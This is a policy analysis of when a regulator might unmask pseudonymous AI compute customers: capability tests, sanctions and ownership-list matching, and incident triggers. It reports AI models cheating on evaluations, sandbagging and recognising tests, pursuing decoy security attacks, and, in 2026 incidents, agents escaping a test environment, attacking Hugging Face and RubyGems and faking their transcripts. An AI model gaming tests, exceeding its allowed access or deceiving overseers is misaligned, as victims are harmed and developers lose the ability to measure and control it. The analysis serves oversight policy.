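METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a trigger based only on the central estimate from its standard method would not have fired. But METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and both intervals include 24 hours. Neither interval would have set off a trigger that required 95% confidence that the horizon was above 24 hours, but both would have set off one that fired unless METR was 95% confident that the horizon was below 24 hours.

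The standard method also makes the customer more likely to keep its pseudonym each time the model cheats, because cheating lowers the model's measured ability. But a regulator would want to know at least as much about a model that looks for ways around its instructions as about one that doesn't.

METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and presumably had to decide how much weight to give each. People can make this kind of judgement when a measurement fails, but a mechanical trigger can't, because it relies on the measurement alone.

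A score can still work as an automatic trigger if the rule fixes everything that affects it: the test, the model version, the tools the model may use, how cheating is treated, the pass mark and the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because scores vary by chance. Suppose the file opens if a model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks, and Tarn's model solves 55% of such tasks on average. The model will score below 50 about 13% of the time. If Tarn can take the test five times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest result, the chance that the file stays closed rises to about half.

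A risk judgement can't become automatic in this way, because its value lies in weighing evidence that nobody listed in advance. Once the judgement has been made, though, the file can be opened automatically.

### Why a customer would rather not know

Suppose a thorough test costs Tarn $1 million, Tarn expects a 20% chance of a dangerous result, and losing its pseudonym would cost it $10 million. A trigger raises the expected cost of testing from $1 million to $3 million, because it adds a 20% chance of losing $10 million. Tarn will then test voluntarily only if the knowledge is worth more than $3 million to it. The figures are invented, but a trigger discourages testing whenever a dangerous result would hurt the customer and skipping the test carries no penalty.

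Tarn has subtler options than refusing to test. It can wait until the model is on sale and has earned some money, or it can test less rigorously. OpenAI's framework describes a rigorous test, in which OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model. The test uses the strongest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the model's parameters, the framework also calls for extra training on the dangerous task. Tarn could do the opposite at every step and truthfully report a low score.

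Astra is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, since OpenAI made a Critical finding even though its own framework made that burdensome. But OpenAI was acting under its own name, so it could get some credit for openness and perhaps some publicity for a powerful product. A customer known only as K-4471 would get no praise for its honesty, and the finding would end the anonymity it signed up for.

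### Models that recognise a test

A model's own behaviour may also distort a test. OpenAI's framework uses the word *sandbagging* for a model that behaves so differently in tests and in real use that the test result is invalid. The company then either finds a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assumes a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The upper estimate is sensible for choosing safeguards, but somebody has to decide how high it should be.

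METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that another testing group, Apollo Research, found that Sol mentioned far less often than the earlier GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them but mentioned them less often.

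OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity test and added decoys, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the decoys in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI treats this as a sign that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what its developer wants. That may be right, but a model that recognised the decoys could also score 0%, and OpenAI's post doesn't report how often either model suspected a test. The experiment also measured willingness to misbehave, rather than how often models hide what they can do.

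METR found the visible misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

A customer could also exploit this ability. The lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss-of-control risk already includes models that may subtly underperform when told to. Before the evaluator arrived, Tarn would only need to tell the model to underperform.

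### Making the test compulsory

If customers gain by not testing, the regulator can require the test. The deadline should depend on something the provider can see, such as the end of the run. The first report on K-4471 gave an end date of around 30 April, so the rule might require a certificate by 30 May, or before any release if that comes sooner. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar sequence inside one company, with a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

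A compulsory test needs a penalty for skipping it, and the simplest is to unmask the customer if the certificate is missing. Skipping the test would then cost Tarn $10 million, while taking it would still cost an expected $3 million. A customer that is nearly certain of a bad result gains nothing by testing, but it loses its pseudonym either way. The rule would be harsh on a small company that couldn't find an evaluator in time, so a customer that can prove it has booked a test should probably keep its pseudonym while it waits.

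The penalty doesn't stop gentle testing. To prevent that, someone other than Tarn has to run the test, with at least the access METR had to GPT-5.6 Sol and a duty to file the result even if Tarn objects. Even this wouldn't settle everything, since METR says that checking whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.

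Findings may also come late. OpenAI's framework requires tests before deployment, and tests during development only if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. A test in May can't stop Tarn's training run, which ended in April. It can still lead the regulator to Tarn before the model spreads, which may be all the regulator needs. But if Tarn publishes the model on 1 May, or someone steals a copy, the regulator may learn Tarn's name too late to act before the model spreads. Testing a saved copy halfway through the run would give earlier warning, though it would miss any ability the model gained afterwards. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. A certificate should therefore expire, so that the trigger can fire at each renewal, even long after the chips have been put to other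 uses.

### Cautious developers and useful science

OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that they were. Coulton wrote in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report from December 2025, that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability. A trigger at the "High" level would by now expose the makers of ordinary flagship models, who are largely the same companies a compute threshold would catch.

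This caution does little harm when the only result is stronger safeguards. But suppose the report itself unmasks the customer. If ten customers report that they can't rule out a Critical ability, and later tests confirm it for four, the other six lose their pseudonyms for being careful, and the trigger's precision is 40%. Later customers will probably be slower to admit doubt. It would be better to unmask only on a confirmed finding, even though confirmation took 25 days in Astra's case.

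Dual-use research, which can serve both harmful and beneficial ends, causes a different kind of error. OpenAI's biology tests include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, which a model built to help vaccine researchers should answer well. A security company's model should be good at finding flaws in software. A high score would be accurate in both cases, so better testing wouldn't help. Identifying these customers is right if the regulator wants to know who holds dangerous abilities, but it exposes two harmless organisations if the aim is to find people who are likely to misuse them.

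A narrower definition would spare some of them. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if its help lets people with only basic training create known threats. A model that only a trained virologist can use might not reach that level, although it could reach the Critical level if it helped experts develop a dangerous new agent. The regulator could also exempt licensed medical research, though someone would then have to check the licences.

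## A match on a sanctions or ownership list

The regulator knows Tarn Labs only as K-4471, which is not on any government's sanctions list. A list match therefore seems an odd trigger for revealing the lab's name, because the regulator would apparently need the name to check the list.

This is less of a problem than it seems, because the regulator doesn't have to do the comparing. Sanctions lists are public, so the provider, or a program that can read the sealed file, can check the names in the file and pass on only the result:

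*unmask when a customer or owner named in the file matches an entry on list L*

The provider can check for a match at sign-up, before it encrypts anything. If it finds one then, there will usually be no training run to report. US companies generally may not deal with anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals list, so the provider would turn Tarn away.

The provider can also screen the stored record again each time the list changes, which is where the trigger is most useful. But if the escrow splits the key among several independent bodies that meet only after a trigger has fired, nobody can open the record for these repeated checks. Either the provider must keep a readable copy, which it probably needs for billing anyway, or verified code of the kind Schwartz and colleagues built must check the record inside protected hardware.

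The record also goes out of date. If Tarn's founders sell the company in February, even an error-free comparison in March will still use the founders' names instead of the new owners'. The scheme would have to require customers to report a change of ownership within a few days, and it would depend on them to comply.

### A listing in the middle of a run

Suppose the government lists Tarn's majority owner on 20 March. By then, Tarn has finished 20 days of its 60-day run and used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider that screens daily finds the match the next morning, but one that screens on the first of each month doesn't find it until 1 April, when the run is just over half done.

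Sanctions law would then probably require the provider to stop serving Tarn, regardless of the escrow scheme's rules. If the provider warns Tarn first, Tarn can copy the half-trained model to another data center. It would be safer to release the name and freeze the account, including the saved copies of the model, at the same time.

But a freeze is expensive if the match is wrong. Tarn's 16,000 chips would sit idle until someone corrected the mistake, at a cost of about $960,000 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour.

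### From two spellings to an alert

In exact matching, the software checks whether two names are identical, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This method produces few alerts but misses many matches, since a name written in another alphabet can have several English spellings.

Approximate matching gives each pair of names a score. One simple method counts the edits (letters added, removed or replaced) that turn one name into the other:

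*score = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name*

The table compares four invented customers with an invented list entry, "Danil Oreski". The length includes the space.

| Name in the customer's file | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Danil Oreski | 0 | 100% |
| Daniel Oresky | 2 | 85% |
| Dana Oreski | 2 | 83% |
| Daniel Orwell | 5 | 62% |

Daniel Oresky could easily be the listed man under another spelling, while Dana Oreski is more likely to be someone else, yet their scores differ by only two points. A cut-off of 80% flags both names, and a cut-off of 90% flags neither. Commercial software also allows for nicknames, word order and the sound of a name, but someone still has to choose the cut-off.

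An alert is only a reason to look further. An analyst typically clears or confirms it in a few steps:

1. Check that both records describe the same kind of thing, since a list contains people, companies and ships.
2. Compare secondary identifiers, such as date of birth, nationality and passport number, or a company's registration number and country.
3. Ask the customer for anything missing.
4. Write down the reason for the decision, so that the same false alarm doesn't come back the next day.

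Secondary identifiers make an enormous difference. Assume that an unrelated name has a 1% chance of scoring above the cut-off against some entry on the list. Tarn's file might contain eight names of directors and owners, which gives it about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm. If the year of birth must also agree, and the birth years of adults are spread over about fifty years, the chance for each name falls to roughly 0.02%, and for the whole file to 0.16%. (The 1% is invented, and real names and birth years are not spread so evenly.)

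List entries often lack a reliable birth date, so an automatic rule has to specify how to treat a missing one. Counting it as a match exposes people who happen to share a name with someone on the list, while counting it as a mismatch protects the listed people the government knows least about.

### TransUnion's name-only alerts

The best-documented failure of list matching comes from consumer credit. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, a credit bureau that offered to compare buyers' names with the Treasury's list. TransUnion compared only first and last names. The report carried an alert, and the dealer refused to sell Ramirez the car, so his wife bought it instead.

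Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged as possible matches in the same way. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses during the period in question. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that these 1,853 people had suffered a concrete harm and could sue for damages over the faulty matching. The other 6,332 could not, because they hadn't shown that anyone outside the company had seen their alerts. The four dissenting justices would have let all 8,185 sue.

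A distinction similar to the majority's matters for escrow. A false match that stays with Tarn's provider resembles the 6,332 unseen alerts, while unmasking sends the match to someone who can act on it. The comparison is loose, since the Court was deciding who may sue in federal court, and the recipients were car dealers and lenders, not a regulator with a duty of secrecy. It still suggests that false matches should be caught before anyone opens the file.

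We can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the case, because that would require the total number of people TransUnion screened. Firms that sell screening software often say that more than 90% of alerts are false, but they have a product to sell and rarely publish data that an outsider could check. The share of alerts that are false also differs from the share of harmless customers who trigger one. No public figure seems solid enough to predict how a compute scheme would perform, so a pilot would have to measure it.

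### When an owner's listing counts against the company

A listed company may own Tarn even if Tarn itself is not on a list. Under the Treasury's long-standing 50 percent rule, if people or companies on the Specially Designated Nationals list together own at least half of a company, directly or indirectly, the restrictions apply to that company too.

Indirect ownership is counted in steps. A company that is at least half owned by listed parties counts as restricted, and its whole stake in the next company down then counts towards that company's total.

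| Who owns Tarn | Listed parties' economic share | Does the Treasury rule cover Tarn? |
|---|---|---|
| One listed company holds 49% | 49% | No |
| Two listed companies hold 30% and 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A listed company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of Tarn | 25% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of a holding company, which owns all of Tarn | 49% | No |

Any clerk with a full list of shareholders would reach the answers in the last column, so the rule works well as an automatic trigger. But the full list can be hard to get. If Tarn's file names only owners with at least 25% of the company, three listed shareholders with 20% each could own 60% of Tarn without appearing in the file.

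The Commerce Department long applied some of its lists more narrowly, under a "legally distinct" standard that did not extend restrictions on a parent company to a separately incorporated subsidiary. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with the affiliates rule of September 2025. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) explains that the rule covers any entity at least 50% owned by parties on the Entity List (foreign parties to whom exports need a license), the Military End User List, or part of the Treasury's list. The rule adds together the holdings of several listed parties.

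An unmasking scheme would have trouble with these unlisted affiliates because the government's combined search tool doesn't show them. Companies have to use private ownership data instead, according to Mondaq. An exporter that can't work out the exact ownership percentages also has to apply the strictest license requirement. That is tolerable for shipping goods, because the exporter can apply for a license, but the same rule used as a trigger would reveal the identity of every customer whose ownership was unclear.

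The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. Four days before that year ended, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the requirements will then return unchanged unless BIS acts again.

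Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. The suspension therefore has little to do with the affiliates themselves. If an unmasking trigger used this definition, a whole group of customers could lose their pseudonyms in January because a trade negotiation had failed. A new truce in February would restore their access to chips, but the regulator would still know their names.

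### New companies and middlemen

A list contains the names a government already knows. Someone who expects to be on it can rent chips through a new company with different directors, and the software will correctly find no match. Setting up a company costs very little compared with the roughly $58 million that Tarn's run would cost. The true owner may also control the company through a contract or a loan while holding less than half of the shares.

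A middleman causes the same problem without any false paperwork. If a reseller rents 16,000 chips and passes them on, the provider's file accurately describes the reseller, not whoever uses the chips. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that intermediaries can hide who ultimately receives the computing power, and that a customer's name, address and signed statement of use may no longer be enough.

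If the purpose is to keep sanctioned parties away from large amounts of compute, a list match misses far too many of them. It will probably catch careless customers and those the government lists without warning, while well-prepared ones get through.

False triggering is less of a worry. Tarn's competitors can't add its owners to a government list, and buying half of Tarn to set off the 50 percent rule would be very expensive. But if the rule were stricter and any listed shareholder were enough to trigger it, a listed investor could expose a publicly traded customer by buying a few of its shares.

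### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The most ambitious attempt to identify who is behind the direct customer is a BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it already binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

US export rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of such chips as data centers there served customers in China.

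Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if two things are true:

- the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to restricted companies
- the supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The company doesn't have to be on any list. A new subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted from its first day if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai. The test closes one of the main gaps in list matching, but it also covers every company from those places, however harmless.

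According to National Law Review, the rule's text doesn't cover chips in US data centers because nobody has exported them. If a Chinese company owned Tarn, the rule would treat 16,000 chips in Malaysia very differently from 16,000 chips in Ohio.

### How much compute 12 million units is

Total processing performance measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

*total processing performance ≈ peak teraFLOP per second × bits per number*

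For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this comes to roughly 15,800. National Law Review uses 15,832 and calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. So do 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed each customer more than twice the threshold amount each year without a license.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. They would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which Tarn's provider reports a run, and more than three years to reach the unmasking level of 3 × 10²⁵. The pseudonymous reports would therefore leave out most customers near the BIS threshold. A regulator using this ownership test as a trigger would have to screen everyone with a few hundred chips, whether or not they had trained anything large.

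The threshold also covers "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system, so an operator can't stay under it by dividing capacity between two connected buildings. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear whether an operator has to add up the compute of separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, neither exceeds 12 million units, but together they reach about 12.7 million, and officials could disagree about whether that needs a license.

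### Looking through the customer

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS also intends the rule to cover a data center whose customer is unrestricted but trains, helps to train, or provides models for a restricted company. The data center's operator can learn about the restricted company only by asking.

To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, a supplier has to obtain information about the checks the data center runs on its customers. These should cover direct and indirect "ownership or control", which is broader than the headquarters test. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says this suggests that BIS takes a broad view of what counts as an ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, saying the license requirement itself covers companies owned or controlled by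 individuals or entities in restricted countries. The boundary isn't yet precise enough for a clerk to apply, since law firms describe it so differently.

If a data center operator refuses to answer, or can't, that raises a "red flag". The supplier is then presumed to know about a forbidden use unless it resolves the red flag before shipping. This removes the advantage of staying silent, much as opening the file of a customer without a test certificate removes the advantage of not testing. The presumption also applies to operators who have nothing to hide but promised their customers confidentiality. Because the supplier can rebut it, someone has to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

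The rule can also cover chips already abroad. If an operator starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even though the chips stay where they are. Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of compute to such companies must have a license by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule doesn't expressly define "significant volume", but WilmerHale says in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

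A notable exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, it can't generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exception spares a large class of ordinary business use, but it also gives customers a reason to relabel other work as recommender systems.

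### Whether BIS had the authority

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale says BIS apparently thought it needed a new law, and considers BIS's authority for parts of the interim final rule unclear.

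The government responds, roughly, that it regulates chips, not computing services. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and asking how a buyer will use exported goods is a familiar form of control. This argument seems fairly persuasive for new shipments, but it is harder to accept for a chip that has sat in the same rack for two years, when the only "transfer" is a different company logging in.

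BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from a 2023 rule, which requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. BIS now says the rule always covered a remote customer that used more than 50% of a data center's compute, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

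BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. That doesn't make the rule unlawful, but an unmasking trigger based on it could fail if a court struck down part of the rule.

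The remote-access rule sets licensing requirements and does not reveal anyone's identity. Above 12 million units, someone must apply to BIS for a license, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule is useful here mainly as evidence of what ownership information the US government now expects companies to collect.

### Which step needs a person

Software can run much of a list trigger. It can fetch the new list each morning, score every name in the file against it, add up shareholdings and apply the 50 percent rule. It can even open the file without human help if a unique identifier, such as a passport or company registration number, matches and the rest of the record doesn't contradict it. Two clerks would rarely disagree about such a match, and a false one would usually come from a mistyped number or a stolen identity.

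A person has to review a match when the name is only similar and the birth date is missing. Deciding whether Daniel Oresky is the listed Danil Oreski, for example, requires someone who can look at the documents and ask questions. European law on airline passenger data also requires a human check of automated matches. A person must likewise decide whether a lender with no shares controls Tarn, or whether a reseller is acting for someone else.

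An analyst at the compute provider is well suited to check a name match, because they can usually see Tarn's details already, so a false alarm exposes nothing new. The analyst would decide only whether the two records describe the same person. If they do, the file opens automatically, without anyone judging whether Tarn deserves it.

This arrangement gives the provider a lot of influence. The provider might clear a doubtful match to keep a customer who pays almost $1 million a day, or confirm one to avoid a fine, as in Takáts's model of banks that report too much. A second analyst at an independent body could review a sample of decisions in both directions, using copies that show only the identifiers. The scheme also needs a deadline, perhaps two working days, because an unresolved alert would otherwise keep the file closed indefinitely. If the deadline passes, it would be better to pause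 the run and send the alert to the independent reviewer, still under the code K-4471, because opening the file would punish Tarn for the provider's delay.

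## An incident traced to the model

Suppose Tarn Labs sells its finished model as an agent, a program that can use a computer without step-by-step instructions. In the autumn a copy of the agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down the appointment system. The regulator has a record that K-4471 trained something large in the spring, and the hospital has a record of an attack. An incident trigger opens K-4471's file once someone connects the two:

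*unmask when finder F records that incident I meets definition D, that model M contributed to I, and that M came from a reported run*

This trigger requires more evidence than the others because the harm may occur months after the run, in another country, on machines unknown to the compute provider.

### From the harm to the code

The last column of this table is a rough judgement, since nobody seems to have followed such a chain back to a pseudonym.

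| Link | Records that could support it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A harm occurred | The victim's system logs, police or medical records | Good, once somebody notices |
| A particular model was involved | The developer's logs, user accounts, traces in the victim's system | Poor for outsiders, better for the developer |
| The model came from a particular run | The developer's training records, a digital fingerprint of the saved model | Good if the developer cooperates |
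| The run has a particular code | The provider's pseudonymous report | Almost certain |

Harm can take a while to notice. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, sometimes undetected for months.

Identifying the model is probably the least reliable step. A break-in can look much the same whether a person or a program did it, and the attacker's internet address may lead only to a rented server. The developer can check its own logs, but those can be wrong too. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, successfully faked their own transcripts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

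A model can also come from several runs. Tarn might train it at one provider and refine it at another, under a different code. The rule has to specify whether to open one file or both.

If the four links hold 95%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain holds about 59% of the time. Raising the model-identification link from 70% to 90% would bring that to 76%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why better identification of models would help more than better record-keeping at the data center.

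If the agent ran on rented chips, the provider can find the customer's account by comparing the IP address and time of the attack with its own records. It doesn't need to know which model was involved. However, this identifies whoever ran the agent, who may not have trained the model.

Today's incident reports don't identify the training run that produced the model. Under California's SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, a report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A pseudonymous scheme would need to add the run's code to these reports, and the office that receives them would need permission to pass them to the regulator that holds the compute reports.

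If Tarn sells the agent under its own name, the hospital may identify Tarn without the escrow. The file would then add only that Tarn is K-4471 and how large its runs were. Unmasking is more useful when a model is used internally, sold under another brand or stolen.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 has the most detailed definition. The section that Counsel Stack reproduces lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

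- someone gains access to the model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

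A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

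The hospital attack would probably not qualify unless a patient was harmed. Even then, officials could disagree about whether Tarn had lost control of the agent or a user had told it to attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The version the governor first signed also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to National Law Review.

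The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complains that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

LawAI also points out that lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems built for a particular use and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a purely digital attack might not count. To address this, the European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, both include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

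California's whistleblower law, as FindLaw reproduces it, also defines "critical safety incident", but under that definition the theft of a model's parameters counts even if it causes only property damage. A trigger that relied on "a critical safety incident under California law" would therefore have two possible meanings.

These duties were written for companies that report under their own names, mainly so that governments could learn about risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to manage their risks and disclose what they find, and on government bodies to check the claims. Singer and colleagues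 say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident reports, and will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

For that purpose a vague definition does limited damage, but a trigger for unmasking needs a sharper one.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ a good deal, and most of them depend on words that two officials could read differently.

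| Law | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | "discovering", "imminent", "serious" |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | The same as SB 53 | "determination", "reasonable", "imminent", "serious" |
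| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No separate deadline in the Act's reporting duty | "undue", "relevant", "serious" |

The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). In both states the urgent notice goes to an appropriate authority, which may be the police, so the regulator that holds K-4471's report might not hear about it that day.

Suppose Tarn's security team has good reason by 5 October to believe that the company's agent attacked the hospital, and is certain on 26 October. New York's deadline would be 8 October. California's would be 20 October if having good reason to believe counts as "discovering" the incident, or 10 November if Tarn has to be certain.

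A panel that advised Newsom recommended in November that California cut its 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would bring Tarn's report forward by 13 days, but arguing over what counts as discovery could still delay it by 21 days. New York's "reasonable belief" test handles this better, although it also requires a judgement about what Tarn knew and when.

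### Four cases from 2026

The companies in these cases were already publicly known, so the cases test the definitions of an incident and not the unmasking.

Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI attributed it to its own agents, which had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. For those four days, nothing in the public record linked the attack to a model, so a trigger that fired on the first report would have had no file to open. OpenAI then disclosed the link itself, which a pseudonymous customer would have much less reason to do.

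SB 53 probably didn't cover the attack under its injury categories, since no one is known to have been hurt. The deception category is harder to rule out because some agents faked their transcripts. An official would have to decide whether an evaluation of hacking was "designed to elicit" deception, and whether the behaviour showed materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks SB 53 will often miss attacks like this one, and notes that public data don't confirm whether the model mainly responsible was large enough for the law to apply.

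OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, but it is less clear whether it had to. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the model behind most of the attack was internal. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July, after the incident began. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report then had to include the internal model. An escrow scheme could avoid this uncertainty, because the provider would report a large run whether or not the customer released the model.

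In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office. LawAI suggests legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. Even if SB 53 had covered the event, its 15-day reporting period would have started in August at the earliest. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

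Models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests that a contractor ran. The trigger defined above would open the developer's file, because the chain leads from the model to its training run. The contractor might have no file, since running a test is not a training run. If the contractor set up the test badly, the regulator would learn the wrong party's name, though the developer could presumably say who ran the test.

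A rule could instead open the file of whoever operated the model, but only if the provider also kept escrowed identities for customers who only run models, which would extend the scheme to far more customers. It seems better to open the developer's file when its own staff ran the test, and otherwise to ask the developer, under its code, who ran it.

LawAI recommends that California make certain events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed. These events include a model carrying out a cyberattack autonomously, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and the theft of an unreleased model's parameters. The next table applies the present rules and the proposed cyberattack category to the four cases. Its entries are interpretations, except where they describe what OpenAI did.

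| Case | SB 53 as written | EU Act as the Commission reads it | "Autonomous cyberattack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Doubtful | Probably covered, and OpenAI reported it | Yes, on LawAI's reading |
| RubyGems | Doubtful | Arguable, and OpenAI didn't report it | Probably |
| Australian health files | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably |
| Meta and Google tests | Doubtful | Unclear | Depends on what the models did |

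LawAI prefers these categories partly because officials can observe the events, rather than having to rely on a developer's view of catastrophic risk. The categories are closer to something a clerk could apply, but "autonomous" still needs a definition, because an agent in a hacking test has been told to attack something, just not the outside company it ends up attacking. A narrower rule might cover only cases where the model entered a computer system without the system owner's permission and the owner confirms this, so that the clerk wouldn't have to judge what the agent intended.

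### Late reports and false accusations

An incident trigger discourages reporting, much as a capability trigger discourages testing. Tarn could keep quiet about the hospital attack, or avoid discovering it by keeping few logs and not reading them. LawAI therefore recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

Protecting those who report might also help. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI mentions a "safe harbor" like aviation's, which protects the reporter from sanctions. For a pseudonymous customer, the most useful protection would be letting it report through the provider under its code, so that filing a report didn't itself reveal its name. If a customer hid an incident that later came to light, the regulator could fine the customer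 and reveal its name.

False accusations are even easier to make. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. By law, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. This is sensible for a tip line, but a trigger that fired on the public's reports would invite false ones from competitors.

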